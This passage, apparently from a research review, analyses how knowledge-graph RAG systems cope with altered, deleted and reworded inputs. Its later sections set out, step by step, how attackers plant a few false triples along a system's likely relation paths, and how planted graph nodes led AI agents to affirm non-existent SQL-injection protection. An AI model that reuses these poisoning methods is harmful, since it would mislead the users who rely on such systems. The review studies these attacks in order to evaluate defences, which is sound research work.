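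The thesis's own figures seem to contradict its interpretation that systems didn't follow the graph because it conflicted with their parametric knowledge. If knowing the right answer made a model resist, it should follow the altered graph less often on questions it could answer alone. But with GCR and slight changes, GPT-4.1-nano followed the graph on 72% of the questions it had known and 67% of those it hadn't. With meaningless characters, both figures were 28%. RoG shows the same pattern. The model's knowledge seems to have had little effect on whether it rejected the graph's answer, though it did affect what the model said after rejecting it. The odd look of the new name probably mattered more, since a string such as "3f9a07bc" could pass for a database code. The faulty key makes this comparison less reliable, because some of the "unknown" answers were known.

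In GCR, a conflict can arise before the final model receives any input. GCR's first model writes out entities as well as relations, and it has to choose among the names in the graph. When the answers were replaced with meaningless characters, the share of questions with a correct path fell from 95% to 85%. RoG plans with relations alone, so changing names had no effect on its paths, and 87% of the questions had a correct path in every version.

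Dell'Oro also tried Think-on-Graph, a system in which the language model explores the graph step by step, choosing relations and entities until it judges that it has enough to answer. It found no path for 77% of the questions with GPT-4.1-nano and for half of them with GPT-4.1. When it did find a path, it gave the altered answer at most 7% of the time, but it also did badly with the original graph. The system failed to run properly, so these results are not evidence that it resists altered facts.

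### Combining a new fact with old ones

In the experiments with altered answers, the model could succeed by copying a name from the end of a path. Using a graph often also requires the model to work out how a new fact affects others. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France while still using its knowledge that the tower is in Paris.

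GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes after being given a premise. Both scored 90% or more when the premise agreed with what they knew, between 60% and 75% when it added something new, and close to 50%, the level of guessing, when it contradicted what they knew. The questions themselves may have caused some of the errors. For example, a model told to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand must say whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti, and it could reasonably consider the other effects of rain on a cactus.

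Yamin and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on an invented knowledge graph, then fine-tuned them on questions with a changed fact. The networks quickly learned to repeat whatever entity the changed fact mentioned. This gives the right answer when the change affects the last step, as in the Eiffel Tower question, but the wrong answer when the change is irrelevant. The networks never learned to ignore irrelevant changes, even though a third of the fine-tuning examples required this. Fine-tuning a trained model to use new facts can therefore teach it to copy them instead. The skill is learnable, though, since accuracy approached 100% when training included the same kind of example from the start.

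Other text in the prompt can weaken the graph's influence, just as memory can. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B judged hypotheses from a causal graph, which records what may cause what. When researchers altered the graph and gave the model nothing else, its answer changed to fit the new graph in 90.1% of cases. Rewriting the same graph in another format changed only 1.0% of answers. When the model also saw the original description, which contradicted the altered graph, its answer changed to fit the graph in only 28.1% of cases. A test with the graph alone can therefore overstate how often a model will follow the graph in a system that also supplies documents.

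### Following the graph or resisting it

Low context bias and low prior bias are both desirable, but most ways of lowering one raise the other. A model that always follows its graph has no prior bias, but anyone who can edit the graph can control its answers. Always answering from what it learned in training would protect the model from a poisoned graph, but would also prevent the graph from correcting its mistakes.

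Suppose the graph and the model disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let $p$ be the share of such conflicts in which the graph is right, and let $b_{\text{prior}}$ and $b_{\text{context}}$ be the two biases. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - p\, b_{\text{prior}} - (1-p)\, b_{\text{context}}.$$

Always following the graph gives an accuracy of $p$, and always resisting it gives $1-p$. Choosing between the two at random never beats the better of them. To do better than both, a model needs some way to tell when to follow the graph.

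Confidence is one such signal. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer with and without the document, and kept the answer whose token probability ranked higher among answers produced the same way. As a share of all questions, errors from context bias fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors from prior bias rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but this gain depends on the document being wrong in half of the conflicts in *ClashEval*. By the formula above, the correction stops improving accuracy once the document is right in more than about 75% of conflicts. Most well-kept graphs should be right more often than that, and for them GPT-4o would have done better by deferring to the document.

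Another argument for following the graph is that it is easier to keep up to date than the model. *TruthfulRAG* (2025) traces many conflicts to people updating external sources while the model's knowledge stays fixed. If a company changes its supplier, someone can edit one triple, and a model that follows the graph gives the new answer at once. When the graph holds private records, there is little alternative to following it, since the model knows nothing about them. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) builds this policy into training data by altering a passage and counting the altered answer as correct. A model trained this way should be easier to correct, but also easier to deceive for the same reason.

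The argument for resisting the graph is that graphs contain errors, such as outdated facts and facts misread from documents. For well-known facts, the model's memory is a useful check on these errors, and this check matters most when an attacker has changed the graph. A graph may be right in 99% of conflicts overall, but an attacker chooses which triple to change, so the probability $p$ that the graph is right on the targeted question is zero, however accurate the graph is on average.

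This resistance is limited, though. Models tend to reject values that look absurd and accept ones that look plausible, and a competent attacker would choose a plausible one. Models also need a correct answer to give instead. In Canedo's experiment, they had one for famous facts, where the graph was least needed, and almost never for the rest. With a private graph, the model has little choice between the two policies. It has to follow the graph or decline to answer, and protection against false triples has to come from outside the model.

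## Removing facts and rewording questions to find where systems fail

To answer a question from a graph, a system has to link the question to the right entities, select a subgraph, reason over it and write an answer. Any of these steps can cause a wrong answer, and a score for the whole system doesn't show which one failed. Researchers have tried to locate the failure by deleting true facts from the graph or rewording the question, keeping the other fixed.

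### Breaking one path to the answer

In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deleted triples from the graphs behind WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). They tested RoG, Think-on-Graph and G-Retriever, which picks out a compact subgraph and passes it to the language model through a graph encoder. In some runs they deleted 5%, 10% or 20% of all triples at random. In others they found the shortest paths between the question's entity and the answer, chose one path at random and deleted one of its triples.

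Accuracy here is the average share of a question's correct answers that appear anywhere in the output, in per cent.

| System and question set | Full graph | 20% deleted | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 76.75 | 72.15 | 65.43 | 50.46 |
| RoG, CWQ | 57.49 | 53.23 | 52.95 | 35.40 |
| Think-on-Graph, WebQSP | 44.19 | 41.61 | 38.25 | 34.63 |
| Think-on-Graph, CWQ | 48.94 | 46.14 | 44.56 | 34.39 |
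| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 53.43 | 50.88 | 49.36 | 29.72 |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 35.39 | 33.78 | 33.56 | 14.86 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the systems often depend on specific paths and fail to use the alternatives. The problem seems milder when the results are compared with the no-graph baselines. By the measure used earlier for corrupted graphs, $(A'-A_0)/(A-A_0)$, RoG kept 57% of the graph's benefit on WebQSP and 79% on CWQ after a path was broken, while G-Retriever kept 83% and 91%. Only Think-on-Graph lost more than half, and only on WebQSP. Some of this resilience is easy to achieve, because a question may have several shortest paths, and a question with several answers loses the route to just one of them.

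Their individual cases support the conclusion better. For the question of which country Justin Bieber was born in, they deleted the triple that gives his nationality as Canadian. The graph still recorded that he was born in London and that this London is in Canada, but all three systems failed. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever answered "Ontario", so both had information from the right area but named a city or province instead of a country. The remaining path was better evidence than the deleted triple, because a person's nationality doesn't establish where they were born.

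The paper acknowledges that some of the deleted facts can't be inferred from what remains in the graph, so reasoning can't recover them. Random deletion also imitates real gaps poorly, because real gaps are irregular. For this reason, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*, built a question set from real updates to knowledge.

### Deleting only facts that the graph still implies

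Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, tried to make sure that every question stays answerable. A program called AMIE3 searched three graphs for rules such as

$$\text{hasParent}(X,Z) \wedge \text{hasChild}(Z,Y) \Rightarrow \text{hasSibling}(X,Y).$$

For each rule, they took up to 30 cases in which the graph contained both the premises and the conclusion. They deleted the conclusion, kept the premises, and had GPT-4 write a question about the deleted fact. The resulting benchmark, BRINK, covers an artificial graph of family relationships and parts of Freebase and Wikidata. In most tests, random numbers replace entity names so that a model can't answer from memory.

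The rules are less reliable than the word "implies" suggests. A rule's confidence is the share of cases with true premises in which the graph also contains the conclusion, and the threshold was only 0.3. Missing facts lower this figure, so a rule can be more reliable than its confidence indicates. In one of the paper's examples, person 139 is the father of person 14, person 205 is the uncle of person 14, and the rule concludes that 205 is 139's brother, although 205 could be the brother of 14's mother.

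As a check, Zhou and colleagues gave language models both the remaining path and the rule. GPT-4o then found the deleted answer in 90% to 94% of cases, which shows that the facts suffice when the rule is given. A system that has to infer the rule itself might have good reason not to commit to an answer.

Many questions have several correct answers, so a system can get a question right by simple lookup and still miss the answer whose triple was removed. The paper therefore reports the share of correctly answered questions for which the system's response included that answer. This share fell for every system on all three graphs once triples were removed. Generate-on-Graph, which asks the language model to fill gaps from its own knowledge, gave at least one correct answer to 60% of questions with the complete family graph and 58% with the incomplete one, but the share of those responses that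 included the removed answer fell from 96% to 28%.

Systems trained on questions of this kind lost less performance when facts were missing. On the Wikidata questions with real names, RoG and GNN-RAG, a similar trained system, had an F1 just under 0.8 with the complete graph and between 0.6 and 0.7 with the incomplete one. The F1 of StructGPT, which has no such training, fell from 0.81 to 0.40. But the trained systems may have learned the particular rules behind the questions, and RoG had trouble with some easy inferences. The untrained system Plan-on-Graph did better than RoG on symmetric relations, where "A is B's sibling" implies "B is A's sibling".

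Zhou and colleagues also sorted the errors by stage. They counted an error as a retrieval failure if the system had retrieved no path that supports the answer, and as a reasoning failure if it had such a path and still answered wrongly. There were about seven retrieval failures for every three reasoning failures. *Mindful-RAG* (2024) had attributed most failures on WebQSP to the language model's reasoning, but that study had not deleted the direct evidence, so retrieval was easier. The category of reasoning failures is also broad enough to include errors on questions that need no inference. In the paper's example, a system had retrieved the triple that names Penelope Wilton as Ian Holm's spouse, but answered the question about his spouse with "Marriage".

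### Memory in place of missing facts

Scores on BRINK rose when Zhou and colleagues replaced the random numbers that labeled entities with real names. Official Freebase codes, such as "/m/02mjmr" for Barack Obama, helped barely more than random numbers. Zhou and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models rely on memory. But names also indicate what kind of thing an entity is and help retrievers that compare wording, so the rise doesn't measure memory alone.

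A no-graph baseline is more direct. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, removed 40% of the triples on the paths to the answers, along with any other relation between the same two entities. These are their Hits@1 scores for Think-on-Graph with two recent language models:

| Model and question set | No graph | Full graph | 40% of path triples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 78.6 |
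| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

With 40% of the decisive facts removed, GPT-5.5 would have done as well on WebQSP with no graph, so its drop of under eight points does not show that it is robust. Only Claude Opus 4.8 on CWQ still did better with the damaged graph than with none.

El Khatib and Difallah's own system, XoG, guesses missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph. With these two models, it stayed about two to six points above the no-graph baseline. They argue that a model relying on memory alone does much worse than XoG, but with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, XoG's lead on the damaged graphs was only 1.6 points on each question set.

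### Rewording the question

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, made no changes to the graph. They tested GNN-RAG, which works in four steps:

1. A program called ELQ links the question to entities in Freebase.
2. Personalised PageRank selects the subgraph. It simulates a random walk that keeps returning to the linked entities, and keeps the entities that the walk visits most.
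3. A graph neural network scores the entities in the subgraph as possible answers.
4. A language model writes the answer.

Llama-3.3-70B reworded the questions in two main ways. Compositional restructuring reverses the order of the steps in a question, adds a true but unnecessary detail about the intermediate entity, or uses another name for that entity. A synonym swap changes only the words for the relation, such as "played by" to "portrayed by". Freebase queries checked that the answer stayed the same.

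Let $E(q, G)$ be the exact-match score for the original questions $q$ with their original subgraphs $G$. Let $q'$ be the reworded questions and $R(q')$ the subgraphs that the software rebuilds from them. Kumar and Mishra split the loss into a part due to the subgraph and a part due to the network that reads it:

$$\delta_{\text{subgraph}} = E(q', G) - E(q', R(q')), \qquad \delta_{\text{network}} = E(q, G) - E(q', G).$$

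| Question and subgraph | CWQ, restructured | CWQ, synonyms | WebQSP, restructured | WebQSP, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, original subgraph | 52.9 | 52.9 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Reworded question, original subgraph | 52.76 | 51.69 | 69.74 | 70.59 |
| Reworded question, rebuilt subgraph | 0.68 | 20.31 | 0.49 | 50.95 |

For restructured questions on CWQ, the subgraph accounts for 52.08 points of the loss and the network for 0.14. The network evidently handles the new wording when given the original subgraph, so the rewording didn't make the questions incomprehensible.

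### Present and reachable answers

Kumar and Mishra report that the subgraph contained the correct answer for 2,612 of the 3,531 restructured CWQ questions (74%), but the system answered only 24 correctly. They attribute this to answers being present but not reachable. An answer is present if its entity is anywhere in the subgraph, and reachable if a chain of triples in the subgraph connects it to the question's entities. Graph networks pass messages along triples, so an unreachable answer receives no information from the question's entities.

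In one of the paper's synonym swaps, which used another way of selecting the subgraph, the subgraph for a question about countries in the Chamorro Time Zone shrank from 6,412 triples to 89. Guam, a correct answer, was still there, but as an isolated entity. The network can also miss a reachable answer. When "What district does Nancy Pelosi represent?" became "What district is represented by Nancy Pelosi?", the correct districts were present and connected, but the network chose the United States.

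Other ways of selecting the subgraph gave very different scores on the restructured CWQ questions, with the same graph network throughout:

| Starting entities and selection | Answer present (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELQ's entities, plain PageRank | 74.0 | 0.68 |
| ELQ's entities, selection method of an older system, NSM | 29.5 | 5.81 |
| ELQ's entities, PageRank weighted by similarity to the question | 52.1 | 14.98 |
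| Correct entities supplied, weighted PageRank | 63.3 | 29.82 |

Systems that avoid PageRank did better. EPR-KGQA, which looks up small patterns of entities and relations, scored 59.2% on the restructured questions. GMT-KBQA, which writes a formal query, fell from 36.9% to 31.9% when the order of a question changed. But ExplaiGNN, which matches patterns over several turns of a conversation, fell from 33.9% to 9.8% on a different question set.

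Kumar and Mishra also passed the graph network's candidates to RoG, a different language model that had been fine-tuned for these question sets. RoG scored 45.62% on the restructured CWQ questions, and 51.43% when its prompt also included predicted relation paths. The paper presents the higher score as recovering most of the loss, but the paths added only about six points, and most of the rise from 0.68% came from changing the language model. In 2025 tests by Zhou and colleagues, RoG answered 40.10% of CWQ questions correctly without a graph, by a more lenient measure, so much of the recovery could come from memory.

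### Whether rewording caused the collapse

The rebuilt subgraphs are very similar to the originals. Their overlap, the number of shared triples divided by the number that appear in either subgraph, is 0.885, so two subgraphs of equal size would share about 94% of their triples. The missing 6% would have to include something essential for almost every question.

Kumar and Mishra's explanation is that PageRank still favours the order of steps in the original question, while the network now needs a different path. This can't be right as it stands, because the original subgraph favours that order just as much, and the network scored 52.76% with it. Plain PageRank also depends only on the linked entities, not on the question's wording. The top linked entity stayed the same for 97.5% of questions, so the rewording had little chance to change the subgraph.

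The appendices weaken the explanation further. The 74% figure describes subgraphs for the original questions, which the paper assumes are the same for the reworded ones. The paper also classifies every answer that was present but missed as unreachable, without counting how many had lost their connecting path. Changing a question from active to passive voice, which needn't alter the order of the steps, lowered the score to 0.51%, and light paraphrasing lowered it to 0.57%. Another run with ELQ's entities and plain PageRank scored 15.38%, although it appears to use the same set-up as the run that scored 0.68%.

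The strongest evidence that something in the rebuilt pipeline failed comes from questions that kept their original wording. When a reworded question failed the quality checks, the experiment used the original instead, which happened for 13.4% of the CWQ questions, or about 473. At the usual accuracy of 52.9%, the system should have answered about 250 of those correctly, but it answered only 24 correctly in the entire set. The unaltered questions may be harder than average, but that could hardly explain so large a gap.

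The experiment therefore needs one more run, with the original questions and subgraphs rebuilt from them. The total loss would then split differently:

$$E(q,G) - E(q',R(q')) = \underbrace{E(q,G) - E(q,R(q))}_{\text{cost of rebuilding}} + \underbrace{E(q,R(q)) - E(q',R(q'))}_{\text{cost of rewording}}.$$

Kumar and Mishra report such a run only for MetaQA, a set of questions about films, and with a different retriever. On questions that need three steps, the network scored 95.88% with the subgraphs supplied with the dataset and 30.69% with rebuilt ones, even when it received the correct starting entities. Rebuilding the subgraphs lowered the score by 65.2 points, and restructuring the questions lowered it by another 0.5. The paper concludes that only PageRank-based systems have the weakness. A simpler reading is that rebuilding caused most of the drop on MetaQA, and may well have done so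 on CWQ.

The synonym swaps raise a similar problem. Kumar and Mishra say the swaps leave the subgraph unchanged, but the same questions scored 51.69% with the original subgraph and 20.31% in the full pipeline. The same network can't give such different results for identical input. In the main text, they attribute the gap to subgraphs built from different starting entities, with an overlap of only 0.041, but an appendix repeats that the subgraph is identical to the one in the clean run. Both statements can be true if "clean run" means a rebuild from the original question, but then 52.9% is the wrong baseline for the effect of synonyms.

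According to another appendix, the restructured questions and the synonym swaps share the same subgraphs when ELQ supplies the entities. This leaves the gap between their scores (0.68% and 20.31%) unexplained, since the network is robust to both kinds of rewording. The appendices don't resolve either difficulty.

The result with the original subgraphs is better supported, though it has limits. With the graph network from NSM, restructuring the questions lowered the score on WebQSP from 68.33% to 57.47%, even though the subgraph stayed the same. On MetaQA, paraphrasing the relation lowered the score of GNN-RAG's network by about 13 points.

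### Language models that read the triples

GNN-RAG scored 52.76% on reworded questions when the subgraph was held fixed, which rules out a failure to understand the rewording as the explanation for its score of 0.68%. Training a better graph network would therefore be the wrong repair, although the 0.68% alone might have suggested it. Finding the right repair requires the missing run, because the final score can't distinguish a poorly rebuilt subgraph from a harmful rewording.

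These results may not carry over to language models that read triples as text. A graph network needs a connecting path to pass information to the answer, but a language model reads every triple in its prompt, so it might only need the answer to appear in one of them. It could pick out an unconnected name that fits the question, or supply the missing link from memory.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *MissDiag*. They gave four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters a question and its supporting triples, then removed up to 30% of the triples. Removing triples at random lowered F1 by 5 to 11 points, and removing those nearest the answer first lowered it by 13 to 21 points. Removing triples that touch the question's entities but not the answer changed F1 by at most 3 points. For NSM's graph network, this last kind of removal raised F1 by 24 points, so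 an average over all kinds of missing facts would combine large losses with large gains.

The models clearly depend on the triples near the answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether they need the path to the answer or just its name. The prompt contains only the remaining triples, so an answer that loses all its triples also disappears from the prompt. Canedo replaced the whole subgraph, which likewise removed both the path and the answer. To separate the two, a researcher could cut the path but keep the answer's name in an unrelated triple, using invented facts so that the models can't answer from memory.

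## Inserting a few false facts into an existing graph

Inserting a false fact into a graph can supply a wrong answer, while deleting a true one makes the right answer harder to find. Researchers first inserted false facts to attack link prediction, in which a model called a graph embedding guesses facts missing from a graph. The model learns a vector for every entity and relation. In TransE, one of the simplest, the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector should be close to the second entity's vector. To complete the triple (Chile, official_language, ?), the model ranks all entities by how close their vectors are to that sum. *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces the attacks to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that adding or deleting a few facts before training could change how plausible a chosen triple looked. Later attacks needed only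 one triple per target. *LLMAtKGE* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick the triple to delete or add and to explain the choice. In most cases this did more damage than earlier methods that also had no access to the embedding model's internals.

Changes that aren't aimed at a particular fact do much less damage. Memariani and colleagues tested six embedding models on seven graphs, adding triples equal to 2–10% of the training set. The most harmful additions lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct entity's rank) by at most about 20%, and usually by less than 10%. These were mostly triples that the models scored as implausible. Adding triples that the models scored highly often improved the ranking, perhaps because some of them were true.

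A planted triple has no effect on an embedding model until the model is retrained. But a KG-RAG system reads its triples when a question arrives, so a planted triple can affect the answer as soon as the retriever fetches it.

### What the attacker knows and does

Zhao and colleagues designed their attack on KG-RAG for someone with limited access. The attacker knows the question and can read the graph, but doesn't know the right answer and can't see the retriever, the language model, the prompts or the system's output. The attacker may only insert triples, because some graphs require extra permissions to change or delete facts. Inserted triples may use only entities and relations already in the graph.

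The attack has three steps.

1. GPT-4 proposes wrong answers that sound plausible, and software matches them to entities in the graph until there are five. For a question about a country, these should be countries or at least places, since a language model would probably reject a person's name.
2. A language model trained on the graph writes relation paths that a system might follow to answer the question.
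3. Software follows each relation path from the question's entity and stops one step before the end. It then adds a triple that leads from there to a wrong answer.

If the relation path is $(r_1, \dots, r_l)$, the question's entity is $e_q$ and the wrong answer is $\hat{a}$, the result is

$$e_q \xrightarrow{r_1} e_1 \xrightarrow{r_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{r_{l-1}} e_{l-1} \xrightarrow{\;r_l\;} \hat{a},$$

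where only the last triple is new. When the graph has too few places to attach a wrong answer, the software picks a random entity $e'$ as a bridge. For a path of two relations, it then inserts both $(e_q, r_1, e')$ and $(e', r_2, \hat{a})$.

The attack is limited to four triples per wrong answer, or 20 per question. The subgraphs that come with WebQSP and CWQ average about 4,200 triples, so adding 20 makes them about 0.5% larger.

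The attacker is stronger than this description suggests, because the model that writes the relation paths in step 2 is RoG's own published model, which RoG also uses to plan its retrieval. The attacker can therefore predict quite well which paths RoG will follow. Zhao and colleagues still count this as limited access, because the attacker does not interact with the running system or observe its internal behaviour. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker would use a published model, but this makes comparisons with other systems unfair to RoG.

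The 20 triples also go straight into the subgraph for one question. Attacking all 1,628 WebQSP test questions in a single shared graph could take up to 32,560 triples, and those planted for one question might interfere with another.

### Michelle Bachelet's languages

One CWQ question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. Bachelet was president of Chile, and the answer key lists Spanish, Aymara, Mapudungun, Rapa Nui and Puquina. With the original graph, RoG went from Bachelet to her nationality, Chile, and from Chile to Spanish, and answered "Spanish Language".

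The attack chose Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch as wrong answers. RoG then retrieved seven paths, all of which begin with Bachelet's nationality:

| Nationality | Next relation | End of the path | In RoG's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | languages_spoken | Spanish | Yes |
| Chile | languages_spoken | Italian | Yes |
| Chile | official_language | French | Yes |
| Chile | official_language | German | Yes |
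| Germany | languages_spoken | German | Yes |
| Chile | official_language | Portuguese | No |
| Chile | official_language | Dutch | No |

Five of the six misleading paths start with the true fact that Bachelet is Chilean and end with a false claim about Chile. The sixth path, through Germany, starts with a false nationality for Bachelet and ends with the true fact that people in Germany speak German.

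RoG now answered "Italian Language, German Language, French, Spanish Language". It named one of the five correct languages both before and after the attack, so its recall stayed at 0.2. Its precision fell from 1 to 0.25 and its F1 from 0.33 to 0.22, because the new answer added three wrong languages, including Italian, which it listed first.

### Results for four systems

Zhao and colleagues tested RoG, GCR, G-Retriever and SubgraphRAG. SubgraphRAG rates each triple's relevance to the question separately and gives the highest-rated triples to a language model as text. GCR and SubgraphRAG used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the final answer.

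As a control, the researchers inserted 20 random triples per question. They took triples that contain the question's entity and replaced the other entity with a random one. The table shows F1 in per cent. G-Retriever has no CWQ results because processing that set would have taken over 100 hours.

| System | WebQSP, original | WebQSP, random | WebQSP, attack | CWQ, original | CWQ, random | CWQ, attack |
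|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.34 | 67.38 | 38.06 | 54.86 | 49.83 | 36.45 |
| GCR | 71.07 | 70.11 | 63.94 | 52.31 | 50.02 | 46.93 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.94 | 66.06 | 50.22 | 49.74 | 47.38 | 41.82 |
| G-Retriever | 52.39 | 52.20 | 46.31 | – | – | – |

On WebQSP, RoG's score fell 32 points under the attack and 3 points with random triples, so the number of extra triples can't explain the damage. But the control doesn't show which part of the attack matters, because random triples rarely end in a plausible answer or lie at the end of a relation path that the system would follow. Planting the same five wrong answers with unrelated relations would have separated the effect of the answers from the effect of the path.

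In its own paper, RoG had an F1 of 49.7 on WebQSP and 33.8 on CWQ without any paths. Judged against those scores, the poisoned graph was worse than no graph on WebQSP and slightly better than none on CWQ.

GCR lost far less than RoG. GCR has a second model choose the final answer, and that model may have rejected false paths. It may also have received fewer of them, because the attack relied on RoG's planner and GCR uses a different model to select its paths. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many planted triples reached GCR's final model, so the reason for its smaller loss is unclear.

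### Wrong answers beside the right ones

RoG's F1 fell from 70 to 38, but its precision and recall on WebQSP show that it did not lose nearly half of its correct answers.

| System | Precision, original | Precision, attack | Recall, original | Recall, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 74.00 | 34.16 | 76.06 | 63.86 |
| GCR | 77.56 | 69.52 | 74.61 | 69.63 |
| SubgraphRAG | 73.96 | 55.08 | 68.05 | 62.14 |
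| G-Retriever | 66.42 | 54.92 | 54.47 | 47.96 |

RoG kept 84% of its recall but only 46% of its precision. If we treat these averages as totals, for every 100 answers RoG gave before the attack, 74 were right and 26 were wrong. After the attack, it would give about 62 right answers and 120 wrong ones. SubgraphRAG shows a milder version of the same pattern.

The answers planted by the attacker account for the whole increase in wrong answers. On average, they made up 49.66% of RoG's output for a WebQSP question, while correct answers made up 34.16%. All other errors made up about 16%, compared with 26% before the attack. The false triples therefore did not merely make RoG answer at random.

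The attack looks more damaging when measured by exact match, which requires the system's full set of answers to match the answer key exactly, so one extra answer is enough to fail. RoG's exact-match score fell from 45.76% to 8.85%, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had answered correctly. That is true if "corrupted" includes adding a wrong answer to a correct list, but RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.61% of all the questions, down from 85.87%.

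Even so, the damage can be serious for users. About half of the WebQSP questions have a single correct answer, and if someone asks where a person was born, a list with the right birthplace and four wrong ones is of little use. The attack also made RoG's first answer less reliable. It was correct for 79.61% of questions before the attack and 48.46% after it, and in 42.75% of cases the first answer after the attack was one the attacker had planted.

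### Retrieved and adopted triples

To affect an answer, a planted triple must be selected by the retriever and then used by the language model. Zhao and colleagues measured both stages for RoG and SubgraphRAG. The retriever selected at least one planted triple in over 90% of the attacked questions. Retrieval offers almost no protection against this attack, because the attack makes its triples match the relations that a retriever looks for.

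The language model filters out more of the planted answers. When SubgraphRAG had retrieved planted answers for CWQ questions, they appeared in its final response only about half of the time. But when any appeared, they tended to make up most of the response. Planted answers averaged 30.3% of SubgraphRAG's output across all attacked CWQ questions, so if they appeared in only about half of the responses, they must have filled roughly two thirds of those.

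Zhao and colleagues suggest that models reject planted answers that conflict with their own knowledge. This rejection can be uneven. In the Bachelet example, RoG left out Portuguese and Dutch but accepted Italian, French and German, although a model that knew Chile's languages would have rejected all five.

When Zhao and colleagues varied the number of planted triples per wrong answer for RoG and GCR, damage increased up to about four triples and then changed little. Triples beyond that sometimes moved a wrong answer higher in the list, but they would also make the attack easier to notice.

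### Whether better graph readers are easier to poison

Zhao and colleagues compared six answering models by giving them the same paths from RoG's retriever. They concluded that models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning. The table below shows the results for WebQSP, with the last two columns giving the loss as a share of each model's original score.

| Answering model | F1, original | F1, attack | Points of F1 lost | Share of F1 lost | Share of Hits@1 lost |
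|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.00 | 22.78 | 18.2 | 44% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.20 | 32.02 | 22.2 | 41% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.51 | 36.19 | 20.3 | 36% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.69 | 33.00 | 24.7 | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 61.33 | 37.31 | 24.0 | 39% | 47% |
| RoG's own model | 70.34 | 38.06 | 32.3 | 46% | 39% |

The claim holds for points lost, since RoG's own model loses the most and Llama-2 the fewest. But a model that starts at 70 has more points to lose than one that starts at 41. As a share of the original F1, the losses range from 36% to 46% and are almost uncorrelated with the starting score (correlation 0.04). Llama-2, the weakest model, has the second-largest relative loss. On Hits@1, RoG's model loses a smaller share than four of the other five models.

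RoG's model also had the highest F1 and Hits@1 after the attack, so replacing it with one of the others would not have improved either score on a poisoned graph. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better on exact match, with 11.81% against 8.85% for RoG's model.

Only one of the six models was specially trained on graphs. It may well have learned to trust paths more than the others do, but its relative loss is only about two points larger than Llama-2's, and a difference that small in a single model is weak evidence for a general trend.

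### Planted facts and newer models

These answering models date from 2023 to early 2025. Two experiments from 2026 used newer models, but neither repeats the attack of Zhao and colleagues. Their success rates are not directly comparable. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) finds this problem throughout the field, where each graph attack has its own test set-up and criterion of success.

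Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, plant false facts in a knowledge graph to spoil any stolen copy. Only the graph's owner has the secret key that filters out the false facts.

Their program, AURA, first looks for a small set of entities that together touch every triple in the graph. For each of these key entities, it creates false links and invented entities, tests how much each one changes a system's answers, and inserts the most disruptive one. With the altered WebQSP graph, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each failed on 95.0% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Wang and colleagues varied the number of insertions per key entity on three question sets, and a single insertion was enough to push this failure rate above 94% on all three.

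This changes the graph far more than adding 20 triples does. An invented entity copies all the links of the original, so one planted item can contain many triples. The graph for the film questions in MetaQA received 252,145 false triples in total. The owner can also test candidates on a working system, unlike the attacker in the study by Zhao and colleagues. The models received everything retrieved around an entity, so they saw false facts for every question, and the prompt told them to use only the retrieved content. The 95% is evidence of how badly newer models can do when false facts are everywhere and the prompt discourages them from using their own knowledge, but not of how they would respond to a few false triples in an otherwise sound graph.

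*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. It used a graph of about 42 million nodes describing the functions and packages in a large body of software. AI agents query the graph through a tool while they work. In the main scenario, the researchers planted a chain of three functions: one receives a user's request, one cleans the input and one runs a database query. The cleaning function did not exist in the actual code. An agent then had to judge whether the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a user's input.

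The agent found no such chain in the original graph and said it could not confirm any protection. Once the graph contained the three planted nodes, nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, accepted the false protection in all 269 valid trials. These include six trials in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim but added caveats. If those six were not counted as acceptances, that model's rate would be 80%.

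The wording of the question made a large difference. The 100% figure came from asking directly whether SQL injection was mitigated. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the function's security, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in 3.3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 6.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.2%. An open question lets a model describe what it found without giving a verdict, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the models detected the false claim.

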